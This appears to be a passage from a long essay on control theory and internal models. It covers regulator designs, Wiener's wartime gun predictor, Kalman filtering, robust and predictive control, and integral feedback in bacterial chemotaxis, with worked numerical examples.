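Wang and colleagues' article in the special issue covers a simpler case, in which the designer knows the frequency but little about the plant. One design they review computes cos 2t and sin 2t from a clock, multiplies each by an adjustable number and adds the results. The error slowly changes the two numbers. Any sine wave with a frequency of 2 is a sum of this kind, so the right pair of numbers cancels the disturbance. This controller has no obvious oscillator, but Wang and colleagues show that a change of variables turns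 it into a copy of the exosystem corrected by the error. Mathematically, at least, it can be described either as a clock and two stored numbers or as an oscillator.

If the designer doesn't know even the sign of the plant's response, the controller can try several internal models. In one design, four candidates run in parallel, but only one controls the plant at a time. A supervising part calculates how large the error could be if the current candidate were suitable, and switches to the next candidate when the error exceeds that limit. The homeostat searched in a similar way, but among 390,625 settings instead of four. Four candidates are enough because at least one is mathematically guaranteed to work, provided the designer knows that the plant is stable and roughly how strongly it responds.

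Other designs handle disturbances that are harder to specify. Isidori, Marconi and Praly (2012), in *Robust design of nonlinear internal models without adaptation*, dealt with an unknown number of sine waves of uncertain size, timing and frequency. Their internal model is nonlinear and does not estimate the frequencies in the conventional way. *Polynomial Internal Models for Finite-Horizon Robust Output Regulation with Unstructured Exogenous Signals* (2026) drops the assumption that a known system generates the signals. It approximates them with polynomials over a limited time, and its controller regulates perfectly when the signals are polynomials up to a chosen degree. This extends the pattern in which one integrator handles a constant signal and two handle a steady rise.

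The principle also applies when the controller has to find its target. Van Scoy and Bianchin (2025), in *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments*, studied algorithms that steer a plant towards an optimal operating point that keeps moving. They showed that an algorithm can track that point if and only if it includes a model of how the problem varies over time.

### The calibration problem

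Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, accept the theorem but question the aim of exact regulation. Zero error requires an exact copy of the exosystem, so someone or something has to set every parameter of the copy to its true value. Integral control, which they call the clearest success of the theory, avoids this difficulty because the equation of a constant signal, dw/dt = 0, has no parameters. A copy of an oscillator already has a frequency to set, and a copy of a physical device or a living cell would have many parameters, which might vary from one moment to the next, so there may be no true value to find.

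Adaptation only partly solves this problem. A controller that adjusts its frequency is designed for a disturbance with one constant frequency, and in effect adds an integrator to store that frequency. If the frequency varies, the error returns. Sepulchre and colleagues also note that adaptation has historically tended to make controllers less robust. One reason is that a controller can learn the frequency only while a disturbance is present. At other times, measurement noise may pull its estimate away from the correct value.

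An inexact copy can still be useful. In the example, an oscillator at 2 with k = 4 more than halved the effect of a disturbance at 2.1, and raising k to 40 would reduce the remaining amplitude from 0.044 to about 0.005. Engineers use the term "practical regulation" for the aim of making the error small instead of zero. But it relies on stronger feedback, and delays and other lags limit how strong the feedback can be in any real loop. Sepulchre and colleagues therefore regard it as only a partial solution.

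One proposal is to regulate events instead of whole trajectories. An event is something that happens at a moment and that an observer can count, such as a nerve cell's spike or a pendulum's passage through its lowest point. Many different motions produce the same sequence of events, so a controller that only has to get the events right has more room for error. For example, fireflies can synchronize their flashes without coordinating their flight.

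Sepulchre and colleagues support the idea with an experiment published in 1995 by Mainen and Sejnowski, who stimulated a single nerve cell from the cortex 25 times with the same constant current. The first few spikes came at nearly the same moments in every trial, but later ones drifted apart. When they used a fluctuating current, identical in every trial, the spikes stayed closely aligned throughout. The experiment shows that a variable biological part can time events precisely, depending on its input. But it involved no controller, so it does not show that cells regulate events in the way Sepulchre and colleagues propose.

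Their own examples are simulations. In one, a model neuron receives unwanted signals that make it fire extra spikes, and a controller adds an inhibitory connection to oppose them. This connection would have to match the unwanted one precisely to restore the neuron's exact voltage, but it only has to be strong enough to prevent the extra spikes, and it did so over a range of mismatched settings. Unlike many regulators, the controller received a signal of every disturbance as it happened, because the neuron that sent the unwanted signals also drove the inhibitory connection. In this respect it resembles feedforward control with a goal that allows some error.

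In the other simulation, four model neurons form a circuit that fires in rhythmic bursts, which drive two motors that push a pendulum. When the pendulum crosses certain angles, a feedback signal advances or delays the next bursts. The circuit's voltages do not trace the pendulum's motion, so the circuit is not a copy of that motion in Francis and Wonham's sense. It still needs some calibration, though less, because its rhythm must suit the pendulum, and a separate adaptive mechanism sets two of its parameters to achieve this.

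Sepulchre and colleagues state that no theory of event regulation exists yet. So nobody can say in general which events a controller can regulate with a badly matched internal model, or whether it needs an internal model at all.

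## Controllers that estimate and predict

For linear plants, the internal model principle requires some controllers to contain a model of outside signals, but not a model of the plant. Many controllers also contain one, because it lets them estimate quantities that no sensor measures or work out the effect of a command before giving it. Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns was an early mathematical study of prediction for control, although their predictor did not model the aircraft's mechanics.

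### The anti-aircraft predictor

A heavy anti-aircraft shell took about 20 seconds to reach its target. The simplest way to predict where the aircraft would be by then was to extend its path in a straight line. Let x be its distance along a course. At a steady speed it moves twice as far in 20 seconds as in 10, so the predicted position is

x(now) + 2 × (x(now) − x(10 seconds ago))

Engineers called this a memory-point method. It triples any error in the present position, so a tracking error of 20 yards moves the aiming point by 60 yards. Wiener counted a shell as a hit only if it burst within 40 yards of the target.

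Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, described his first attempt at a better predictor, a circuit that approximated perfect anticipation. In simulations it predicted well while the aircraft flew straight but overshot enormously when the aircraft changed course. Making it more accurate on the straight parts made the overshoot worse. He therefore looked for the best compromise, which he defined as the predictor with the lowest average squared distance between predicted and actual positions. Its prediction is a weighted sum of recent positions, and Wiener's tests used eleven of them, one second apart. To find the weights, he used autocorrelations, which measure how strongly a value depends on the value a given time earlier. For example, if the numbers in a series average zero and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, the best prediction of the next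 number from the last one alone is 0.8 times the last one.

Bigelow first tried the method indoors. Clockwork moved a light across a wall, and a person tried to follow it with a second light, using a control designed to give the hand misleading sensations. The second light traced a wandering track rather like an aircraft's. Bigelow adjusted the predicting circuit to fit earlier runs, and it then predicted new ones well. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) recounts a demonstration in July 1942 at which George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories operated the apparatus and had "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, who ran the government's research on aiming guns, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

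Real aircraft were harder to predict. Wiener had recordings of two test flights, numbered 303 and 304. On flight 303, which had also supplied the autocorrelations, his prediction was closer than the memory-point prediction at 90 of 134 points, but it scored only 43 hits against 41. On flight 304 it scored 48 against 53. His definition of the best predictor was partly responsible, as he had recognised. It gives great weight to turning a miss of a mile into a miss of half a mile, which does the enemy no more harm. In January 1943 he reported a second comparison, in which the statistical method corrected only the sideways errors of a straight-line prediction. The numbers of hits were:

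| Flight | Line from a fixed early point | Line from 10 seconds back | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| 304 | 35 | 55 | 49 |

Wiener thought the result was poor mainly because an aircraft has a good chance of changing course within 20 seconds, and no analysis of its past can remove that uncertainty. He concluded that existing equipment was closer to the best possible than he had expected. Designing a better predictor would require data from tens or perhaps hundreds of flights. The National Defense Research Committee ended the project that month. Mindell adds the practical objections that the theory assumed a very long record of the past, whereas gunners had only seconds, and that the predictor needed a large and complex circuit. He still finds the decision to end the project odd, because Wiener's two contracts had cost little more than $30,000.

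The M-9 gun director, a simpler machine, soon succeeded against the V-1 flying bomb. Its calculations treated the target's height as constant, and it worked best against aircraft flying straight and level. Bomber crews learned to avoid flying this way, but the V-1 had no crew to take evasive action. Between 17 July and 31 August 1944, guns with M-9 directors, radar and shells that exploded near their targets brought down 1,286 V-1s, about a third of the attack.

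### How cybernetics and control engineering parted

In Najafi and Galison's interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), the historian Peter Galison argues that the main lesson Wiener drew from this work was to treat both pilot and gunner as servomechanisms within one system. Nobody on the ground could question the pilot, so only the aircraft's movements mattered. If it rocked from side to side, the cause could be the pilot, the airframe or the wind. Wiener soon extended this approach from flying to purposeful behaviour in general. Galison also describes the predictor as starting each run without data and learning to imitate one particular pilot. In the final tests, however, Wiener calculated the weights beforehand from recorded flights, so the tests give little support to the idea that the machine captured an individual's intentions.

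Mindell thinks Wiener put into words ideas that engineers already had. In May 1941 the MIT engineer Harold Hazen urged Weaver to study "the human being as a servo". A year later, E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed gun tracking as a negative feedback loop that ran through the operator's eye, brain and muscles. Wiener's writings on cybernetics hardly mention Black, Nyquist, Bode or Hazen. Mindell connects this partly with secrecy. Wiener could not describe his military work openly, so he presented the ideas in terms of biology and philosophy, while engineers with military contracts had to keep quiet until at least 1945.

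After the Second World War, control engineers organised as a profession. Bissell (2009), in *Control engineering and the professional societies*, found that eleven committees of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers were interested in control at some time between 1947 and 1957. American radio engineers formed a dedicated group in 1955, and a conference in Heidelberg in 1956 led to the International Federation of Automatic Control. Control engineering did not have to develop separately from cybernetics. In October 1940 Hermann Schmidt, who chaired the German engineers' committee on control, had lectured on how control related to economics, social science and culture, much as cyberneticians later did.

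In Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, including a research field, a philosophy, a fad and a theory of automation. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach's review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts cybernetics with Shannon's information theory, which lasted because it was a definite mathematical framework that people could apply in any context. Cybernetics began to fade by the end of the 1960s, as its founders died and artificial intelligence took its place within computer science.

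Control engineers meanwhile kept using Wiener's mathematics. According to Mindell, Wiener's 1942 monograph on prediction became a basis for the postwar theory of optimal estimation, the subject of Kalman's best-known work.

### The Kalman filter

Wiener's method described a signal by its statistics. The filter that Kalman published in 1960 instead uses a model of the process that produces the signal, which consists of the plant's equations and the size of the random influences on the plant and the sensors. The filter stores only its current estimate of the state and a measure of its uncertainty, so it does not need a long record of the past.

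A Kalman filter repeats two steps. First, it runs the plant's equations forward to predict the next state and measurement. Then, when the measurement arrives, it moves its prediction part of the way towards the measured value. The second step is a form of negative feedback that acts on the prediction error instead of the difference between the setpoint and the measured output.

Take the earlier example in which the heated room had cooled to 16 degrees and its equation predicted 18 after half an hour. At a steady 2 kilowatts the room would eventually reach 25 degrees, and it covers about 22 per cent of the remaining distance in that time:

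16 + 0.22 × (25 − 16) = 18

The filter also calculates the variance, or average squared error, of this prediction. Let it be 1, including an allowance for draughts and anything else the equation omits. The thermometer's random errors have a variance of 0.25, and it reads 17. If the filter moves a fraction K of the way from the prediction to the reading, the variance of the result is

(1 − K)² × 1 + K² × 0.25

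This is lowest when K = 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The new estimate is therefore

18 + 0.8 × (17 − 18) = 17.2

The estimate's variance is 0.2, lower than that of either the prediction or the thermometer. With a much worse thermometer, whose errors had a variance of 4, K would be 0.2 and the estimate 17.8.

With more state variables, the filter can estimate things that no sensor measures. If its model includes the walls, and the air keeps cooling faster than predicted, the filter lowers its estimate of the wall temperature too. For a linear plant with known equations and normally distributed noise, no other estimator has a lower average squared error. (Some neuroscientists think that people estimate the position of their limbs in a similar way.)

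These advantages depend on the designer estimating the model's uncertainty accurately. Suppose someone leaves a window ajar, so that the room settles at 21.7 degrees instead of 25. If the designer assumes that unmodelled influences add 0.4 to the variance every half hour, K settles at about two thirds and the filter's estimate settles at 22.0 degrees. But if the designer assumes that the equation is perfect, K shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches 25 degrees whatever the thermometer reads. Engineers can detect such mistakes from the prediction errors. In a correctly designed filter, these errors average zero and do not depend on earlier ones, so a long run of errors in the same direction shows that something is wrong.

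### The separation principle

Most controllers need the plant's state, but a filter supplies only an estimate of it. Under certain conditions, the separation principle allows a designer to find the best filter without regard to the control task, and to find the best control rule as if the controller knew the state exactly. Applying that rule to the filter's estimate then gives the best possible controller.

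A single step shows why. Suppose the aim is to make the average squared difference from 20 degrees as small as possible half an hour from now, and the present estimate is 17.2. That average is

(expected temperature − 20)² + variance

The heater's power affects only the first term, so the best choice is the power that brings the expected temperature to 20, about 2.5 kilowatts. The precision of the estimate doesn't change this choice.

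The principle holds if the plant is linear with known coefficients, the noise is normally distributed, the penalty to be minimized is quadratic (a sum of squares and products) and the controller remembers all its measurements and commands. In a greenhouse where the plants die below freezing, the penalty is not quadratic. The controller needs to add extra heat as a safety margin when its estimate is uncertain, so it cannot treat the estimate as exact.

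If the plant's coefficients are unknown, a controller can issue commands that help estimate them, much as Wiener's drivers make small turns of the wheel on an icy road to test how the car responds. A controller that treated its current estimate as correct would not choose commands for this purpose.

Whether a linear rule is best also depends on what the controllers remember. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen described a linear problem with quadratic cost and Gaussian noise in which two controllers act in turn, and the second does not know what the first measured. A nonlinear rule does better than any linear one because the first controller can use its action to signal to the second.

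### Doyle's result and robust control

The separation principle also assumes that the plant matches the model. A controller without a filter has some protection against a mismatch. If it measures the full state, acts through a single actuator and minimises a standard quadratic cost, it stays stable as long as the actuator has more than half its expected strength. Adding a Kalman filter makes it a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, where "Gaussian" refers to normally distributed noise. John Doyle's 1978 paper "Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators" showed that these controllers have no guaranteed safety margins.

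Doyle proved this with an unstable plant that has two state variables. Let m be the actuator's real strength as a fraction of the strength in the model. For one choice of costs and noise levels, the stability of the loop depends on the polynomial

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m)

Deviations die out only if all its roots have negative real parts. This requires the last term to be positive, so the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1 per cent stronger than expected. It also becomes unstable if the actuator is more than about 7 per cent weaker. With the full state available, the same control rule would tolerate any m above 0.2. The filter narrows this range because it predicts the effect of each command from the expected strength of the actuator. A small discrepancy therefore makes the estimate wrong, and the large gains in this design magnify the error.

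A controller with a Kalman filter can still be robust, but a designer has to check each one. Doyle and Stein soon found that, for many plants, designing the filter as if the actuator were noisy recovers much of the lost margin.

The broader response was robust control, which makes the model's errors part of the design problem. The designer specifies a model and, at each frequency, the largest fraction by which the real plant might differ from it. If the loop is stable with the model itself, it is stable with every such plant (provided the errors do not add or remove instabilities) as long as

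|L / (1 + L)| × largest fractional error < 1

at every frequency, where L is the loop's transfer function with the model. If the plant's response could be wrong by half, the first factor must stay below 2. At a frequency where the bending of a structure could make the response wrong by 200 per cent, the factor must stay below 0.5, so the feedback there has to be weak. Methods such as H-infinity control, which engineers developed in the 1980s, search for controllers with the best worst-case performance. These controllers usually still contain a plant model. They give up some performance on the expected plant so that they also work acceptably on its neighbours.

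### Smith predictors and internal model control

In 1957 Otto Smith designed a controller for plants with delays, now called a Smith predictor. In the earlier shower example, the half-second delay meant that k, the strength of the bather's corrections, had to stay below 3.14. A Smith predictor records the last half-second of tap movements, calculates from them how much the water still in the pipe will change the temperature, and adds this change to the temperature at the skin. The controller can then base its corrections on the water leaving the tap now.

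If the predictor uses the exact delay, corrections of any strength are stable, although the bather still feels each change half a second late. If it assumes a delay of 0.4 seconds, k again has a limit, at about 15.7, which is still five times the original. Smith's method does not work for an unstable plant, because any difference between the plant and the model then keeps growing. Bin and colleagues describe Smith's scheme as incorporating an internal model, but this is a model of the plant, not the exosystem.

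Internal model control, which Carlos Garcia and Manfred Morari set out in 1982, uses "internal model" in the same sense. The controller runs a model of the plant in parallel with the plant, subtracts the model's output from the measured output, and feeds back only the difference. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, the difference is zero and the controller works in open loop.

To hold the heated room at 20 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside, the controller first supplies the usual 1.5 kilowatts, because its model assumes that each kilowatt warms the room by 10 degrees. But if the window is ajar, each kilowatt adds only 8.33 degrees, and the room settles at 17.5. Since this is 2.5 degrees below the model's prediction, the controller aims 2.5 degrees higher and supplies 1.75 kilowatts. The room then settles at 19.6, after the next correction at 19.9, and eventually at 20,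 even though the model is still wrong.

Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − g/10, where g is the room's actual response in degrees per kilowatt, so the error shrinks if g is between 0 and 20. It grows if the room responds more than twice as strongly as the model predicts, or in the opposite direction. Correcting for only a quarter of the difference each time would raise the upper limit for g to 80 but slow the approach to 20 degrees.

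Writing out the rule for one correction gives

new power = old power + (20 − T)/10

The terms that came from running the model have cancelled, leaving an integrator in which only the number 10 remains from the model, as a setting. Internal model control of a plant with simple dynamics often reduces to a PID controller in the same way. In such cases, an engineer could build the controller with or without a separate plant model inside it, and it would behave the same.

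### Model predictive control

In model predictive control, the controller uses its plant model at each step to simulate the effects of possible commands over a fixed period ahead. It searches for the sequence of commands that best meets its objective within the stated limits, carries out the first command, measures the result and starts again. Oil refineries adopted the method in the 1970s, partly because they are often most profitable when running close to a limit on temperature or pressure.

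Suppose a 2-kilowatt heater keeps the room at 16 degrees overnight while it is 5 degrees outside, and the occupant wants 20 degrees at eight o'clock. At full power, the room needs about 70 minutes to warm up. A predictive controller therefore starts at ten to seven, whereas a thermostat whose set point changes at eight starts heating only then. If a window is ajar, however, the room reaches only 18.9 degrees by eight, even with the predictive controller. Measuring the temperature during the warm-up does not help, because the heater is already at full power.

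When the heater has spare power, repeated measurement reduces the effect of a wrong model but may not remove it. If the controller sets the heater's power every half-hour to bring the predicted temperature to 20 half an hour later, the open window leaves the room at 19.4. To remove the remaining error, designers usually add a model of the disturbance.

Brändle and Allgöwer (2025), in *IMMPC*, found a way to do this for constant disturbances and for sine waves of known frequency, without a separate part that estimates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, the controller predicts changes instead of levels. Let the room's equation be

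T(k+1) = aT(k) + bu(k) + d

where d is constant but unknown. Subtracting the same equation for the previous step gives

ΔT(k+1) = aΔT(k) + bΔu(k)

where Δ means the change since the step before. The disturbance has disappeared, so the controller can predict changes without knowing it. The controller chooses Δu and adds up these changes to get u, which is integral action. A sine wave w that repeats every ten steps obeys

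w(k) = 1.618w(k−1) − w(k−2)

so combining each temperature and command with its two predecessors in the same proportions removes the wave from the prediction. These combinations embody the model of the exosystem. When the disturbance changes in a way that the model does not include, the prediction is wrong for a few steps until the stored values are all recent enough.

Brändle and Allgöwer tested their controller on a laboratory rig with four water tanks and two pumps. Each pump sends some water straight to one lower tank and some to an upper tank that drains into the other lower tank, so each pump affects the levels in both lower tanks. The controller had to bring these levels to targets that it could detect only through the error, without letting the water in any tank rise above 22 centimetres. Every second, it simulated the next 40 seconds.

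The controller used a linear model of a nonlinear rig, but the water still reached every target that the limits allowed. When a target was out of reach, the water settled at a nearby level without noticeable windup. The controller also corrected for the effects of a valve that the researchers opened at 400 seconds and closed at 500. A sudden change of target at 200 seconds briefly took the rig slightly over its limits, because the model left out some of the rig's fast and nonlinear behaviour. The experiment used the version of the controller for constant disturbances. Brändle and Allgöwer tested the version for sine waves only in simulation, where it also followed targets that were within reach.

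Their proof that the controller respects its limits assumes an accurate plant model. A follow-up, *Robust IMMPC* (2026), allows for disturbances within a specified set, so its guarantee depends on how well the designer estimates the model's possible error. In its four-tank experiment, a sudden change in the error and behaviour missing from the model together exceeded that set after about 150 seconds, again causing a minor violation of the limits.

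### Adaptive control

Internal model control corrected the room's temperature but left the wrong model unchanged, whereas an adaptive controller updates the model. In the room with the open window, 1.5 kilowatts kept the temperature 12.5 degrees above the street's instead of 15. The controller can therefore revise its figure from 10 degrees per kilowatt to 8.33 and supply 1.8 kilowatts, which brings the room to exactly 20 degrees with one correction. It will also choose the right power if the occupant later asks for 22 degrees.

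This works only if the controller attributes the error to the right cause. Suppose the window is shut but the street has cooled to 2.5 degrees, while the controller still assumes 5. The room again settles at 17.5 degrees. The adaptive controller makes the same revision and supplies 1.8 kilowatts, but this time the room overshoots to 20.5. Internal model control, with its fixed model, would have supplied 1.75 kilowatts and reached 20 at once.

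Distinguishing the two causes takes readings at two different powers, because the temperature rises by 8.33 degrees per extra kilowatt in one case and by 10 in the other. But a controller that regulates well keeps its power nearly constant in steady weather, so it gathers little information for keeping its model accurate. Adaptive controllers can also fail when the form of the model is wrong. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that several standard designs could become unstable if the plant had fast dynamics that the model left out.

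### Learning a rule without a plant model

Direct policy learning, a form of reinforcement learning, adjusts the control rule itself and keeps no explicit plant model. Take the plant

x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k)

with the rule u = −Kx, where the cost of a trial is the sum of x² + u² over all steps, starting from x = 1. A learning program that has no information about the 2 can still compare trials. K = 1.1 costs 11.6 and K = 1.3 costs 5.3, so the program increases K. If it continues in this way, it ends up near K = 1.62, where the cost is 4.24. A designer who knew the plant's equation could have calculated this value without any trials, and the two finished controllers would be identical.

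The homeostat also searched without a model, but it tested only whether a setting worked, not how well. Like the homeostat, a learning program has to try bad settings on the real plant. In this example, any K below 1 or above 3 makes x grow without limit.

A plant model becomes more useful when the task changes. If the designer decides that the u² term should count ten times as much, someone with the equation can immediately recalculate the best K as 1.52, while the program needs new trials. This fits Wentworth's conclusion that a variety of tasks makes detailed stored information necessary. It doesn't settle whether an observer could recover a plant model from the choices of a program that had learned many tasks.

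Some recent designs use recorded data instead of equations or continual trials. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) concerns several controllers that pursue separate objectives. Each contains a copy of the exosystem, which the designer has to know. The designer doesn't need the plant's equations and calculates the other settings from a limited set of noisy recordings. Unlike in adaptive control, the designer finishes these calculations before the controllers start running.

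*Data-Driven Output Regulation via Predictive Control* (2026) goes further and makes predictions directly from recordings. For a linear plant, a controller can predict a new response by adding and subtracting old ones. Suppose that in two recordings of the plant above, x = 1 and u = 1 led to 3, while x = 1 and u = −1 led to 1. To predict the result of x = 3 and u = −5, the controller finds the combination of recordings that gives these values, which is four times the second minus the first. The same combination of results gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, which is correct. The controller doesn't need to calculate the coefficient 2, because the two recordings fully determine it.

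Noise makes such predictions less reliable. If the second recorded result was wrong by 0.1, the prediction is wrong by 0.4. The method therefore penalises combinations with large multipliers. In one example, the controller steers a vehicle along a road with regularly repeating bends. Regulation is exact when the recordings contain no noise. With noisy recordings an error remains, and it shrinks as the noise decreases.

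## Internal models in cells and nervous systems

An engineer can check a controller's design to see whether it contains a model, but biologists have to infer what is inside a cell or an animal from how it behaves. In cells they have mostly looked for internal models in the control-theory sense, which are parts that can reproduce outside signals, and in nervous systems for forward models, which predict how the body will respond to a command.

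### How a bacterium adapts

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that point it in a new, random direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of an attractant, such as a food chemical, at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the concentration moments earlier. While the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often and so swims for longer in the right direction. This guided movement is called chemotaxis.

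Chemotaxis works only if tumbling returns to its usual rate once the concentration stops changing. A cell that kept suppressing its tumbles in rich surroundings could not respond to even richer ones. Biologists call a complete return to the usual rate "perfect adaptation". According to the Biocircuits course text *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the resting rate of tumbling stays the same across background concentrations that vary more than 100,000-fold.

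Receptors on the cell's surface control the tumbling. When they are active they trigger it, through a messenger protein, and attractant quickly makes them less active. A slower process then restores their activity. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, methyl groups, which make receptors more active, and another called CheB removes them. In the simplest model that adapts exactly, CheR works at a constant rate and CheB acts only on active receptors. If m is the number of tagged receptors and a the number of those that are active, then

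dm/dt = r − ba

where r and b measure how fast the two enzymes work. (This leaves out a limit on CheB's speed, which does not affect the argument.)

With r = 1 and b = 4, the number of tags is steady only when a is 0.25. Suppose half the tagged receptors are active, so that m is 0.5. Attractant then reduces the active share to a quarter, so activity drops to 0.125 and tumbling becomes rarer. CheB now removes only 0.5 tags per unit of time while CheR still adds 1, so m climbs until it reaches 1. Activity is then a quarter of 1, which is 0.25 again, and the cell tumbles as often as before. This is integral action, since m accumulates the difference between a and 0.25. The reference value is the ratio of r to b and isn't stored in any molecule.

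Both assumptions matter. If CheB also worked on inactive receptors, but a tenth as fast, activity would settle at 0.227 before the attractant arrived and at 0.192 afterwards, about 15 per cent lower. Some evidence supports the assumption about CheR. A cell has only about one CheR molecule for every twenty signalling complexes, so each CheR molecule should be working all the time.

### The experiment and the argument for integral feedback

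In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler simulated a more detailed model with thousands of random changes to its parameters. Adaptation usually stayed close to exact, although the time it took varied greatly. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this in living cells. They engineered bacteria in which an added chemical determined how much CheR each cell made, then filmed the cells before and after giving them a saturating dose of attractant. They measured precision as a ratio of tumbling rates before and after adaptation, so that 1 means an exact return. Biocircuits read these values off the published graphs:

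| CheR, relative to normal | Precision | Minutes to adapt | Tumbles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 22 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 13 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 9.0 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.83 | 4.9 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Across a fifteenfold range of CheR, the time to adapt fell by a factor of about 22 and the tumbling rate more than tripled, while precision stayed within about 20 per cent of 1. The course text describes the range as about two orders of magnitude, which is wider than the points it plots. The simple model gives the same pattern. Doubling r raises the resting activity from 0.25 to 0.5, but activity still returns to 0.5 after attractant arrives. The measurements are too scattered to establish that the return is exact, but they do count against any mechanism that needs a finely adjusted amount of CheR.

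Tau-Mu Yi, John Doyle and colleagues explained the result in 2000 by showing that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback. They argued that any robust mechanism for perfect adaptation must contain it in some form. Their reasoning resembles Francis and Wonham's. After adaptation, the attractant is still suppressing the receptors, yet their activity is back to normal, so something in the cell must be compensating by a different amount at each concentration. In the model, m provides this compensation. It can settle at many different values only because its rate of change depends on the activity and not on m itself.

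Later measurements found limits to this precision. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues, in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, used cells with a single type of receptor and detected a loss of precision at attractant concentrations as low as 10 micromolar. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation became less precise as the concentration rose. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports that precision also varied between individual cells, with a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the mean, and attributes this to differing proportions of two receptor types. A real receptor has only a few sites for methyl groups, so m cannot rise indefinitely. A cell whose sites are all full cannot compensate further, like a heater already at full power.

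### Sontag's theorem

Francis and Wonham's theorem applies to a controller that is separate from its plant and keeps working when the plant changes. Nobody can divide a bacterium into controller and plant this way, or easily test what happens when one part changes arbitrarily. In *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003), Sontag replaced both requirements with a condition he called signal detection, which is that the output must respond to sudden changes in the input.

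A condition like this is necessary because otherwise a system whose output never changes would count as adapting to every input, even though it contains no internal model. The condition also suits biology, since a bacterium has to detect a change and then return to normal, whereas a car's suspension is designed to keep passengers from noticing a bump.

Let u be the input, such as the concentration of attractant, and y the output, such as the activity of the receptors. The theorem has four main conditions:

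- For every input in some class, the system's state stays bounded and y returns to the same value.
- An exosystem that keeps coming back close to its starting state generates the inputs. This covers constants and sine waves but not a steady rise.
- The input enters the equations only in proportion to u, and it affects y, or a particular derivative of y, in every possible state of the system.
- The equations meet two technical requirements that allow a change of coordinates over the whole range of states. Linear systems always meet them.

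The system's equations can then be rewritten with two groups of variables. The first group receives the input. The second receives only y and, once y is back at its usual value, can generate every input in the class by itself. Sontag called this second group an output-driven internal model.

The core of the proof is short if u directly affects the rate of change of y. If y stays at its resting value, its rate of change is zero. That rate is the sum of a term that depends on the system's state and a term proportional to u, so the two terms must cancel at every moment. Anyone who knew the state could therefore calculate u. Since y is constant, the information needed to calculate u must be in the second group of variables, which are running without any outside signal.

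Sontag illustrated the theorem with another model of *E. coli*, which tracks receptors with and without attractant bound. In this model, the total concentration of receptors accumulates the error in activity. He remarked that the theorem is unnecessary here, because the integrator is visible once the model is written down. The integrator is also a quantity that a chemist could measure.

### A circuit with no visible feedback

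In many cells a signal acts on a target along two routes, a fast one that stimulates it and a slower one that suppresses it. Biologists call this arrangement an incoherent feedforward loop. Bin and colleagues work through one that Sontag and two co-authors analysed in 2011. The input u promotes both a suppressor x and an output y:

dx/dt = αu − δx

dy/dt = βu/x − γy

Because y does not affect x or u, a diagram of the circuit contains no feedback from the output. Suppose all four constants and u equal 1, so that x and y also equal 1. If u jumps to 2, production of y doubles at once, because x has not yet changed. The output climbs to about 1.28. Meanwhile x rises towards 2, the ratio u/x falls back to 1, and y returns to 1. The circuit adapts perfectly to any constant input.

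It meets Sontag's conditions, so it must have an output-driven internal model. Define

z = αy − β log x

with the natural logarithm. Its rate of change is

dz/dt = α(βu/x − γy) − β(αu − δx)/x = βδ − αγy

The two terms that contain u have cancelled. What remains is zero when y is at its resting value, βδ/αγ, and otherwise proportional to the error. With the constants at 1, it is just 1 − y. In the example z starts at 1 and ends at 1 − log 2, or about 0.31, and the drop of 0.69 is the total amount by which y overshot, added up over time. Replacing x by z in the equation for y gives

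dy/dt = u × e^(z − y) − y

so z depends on y and y depends on z. The same circuit now looks like integral feedback.

No molecule in the cell has the concentration z, but z could still be real, since scientists often work with quantities that combine others, such as the total concentration of receptors in Sontag's example. A better test is to disturb the circuit somewhere other than its input. Suppose the cell starts making y from a second source at a constant rate of 0.5. If the integrator were a separate part, it would detect the excess and cut production until y returned to 1. Here y settles at 1.5 whatever the input is, because x does not depend on y. In the new coordinates, the rate of change of z becomes 1.5 − y, so the disturbance changes the supposed integrator's reference value from 1 to 1.5. The circuit behaves like an integral controller only in its response to changes in u.

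The adaptation is also more fragile. If the cell makes a little suppressor without any input, at a rate of 0.1, the output settles at 0.91 when u is 1 and at 0.95 when u is 2. Sontag (2025), who proved the theorem, notes in *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* that feedforward adaptation generally depends on such balances between parameters. He also concedes that changing coordinates usually alters the wiring diagram, so the practical value of the internal model principle for analysing such circuits "is not always clear".

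A separate physical variable may not be enough for a model in any interesting sense either. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann, 2026) gives the example of a weight on a damped spring, with its velocity as the output. Under a constant force, the velocity returns to zero and the spring ends up stretched by an amount proportional to the force. Position is the integral of velocity, so the weight's position is an internal model of constant forces, and the same is true of a kitchen scale.

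### Telling feedback from feedforward

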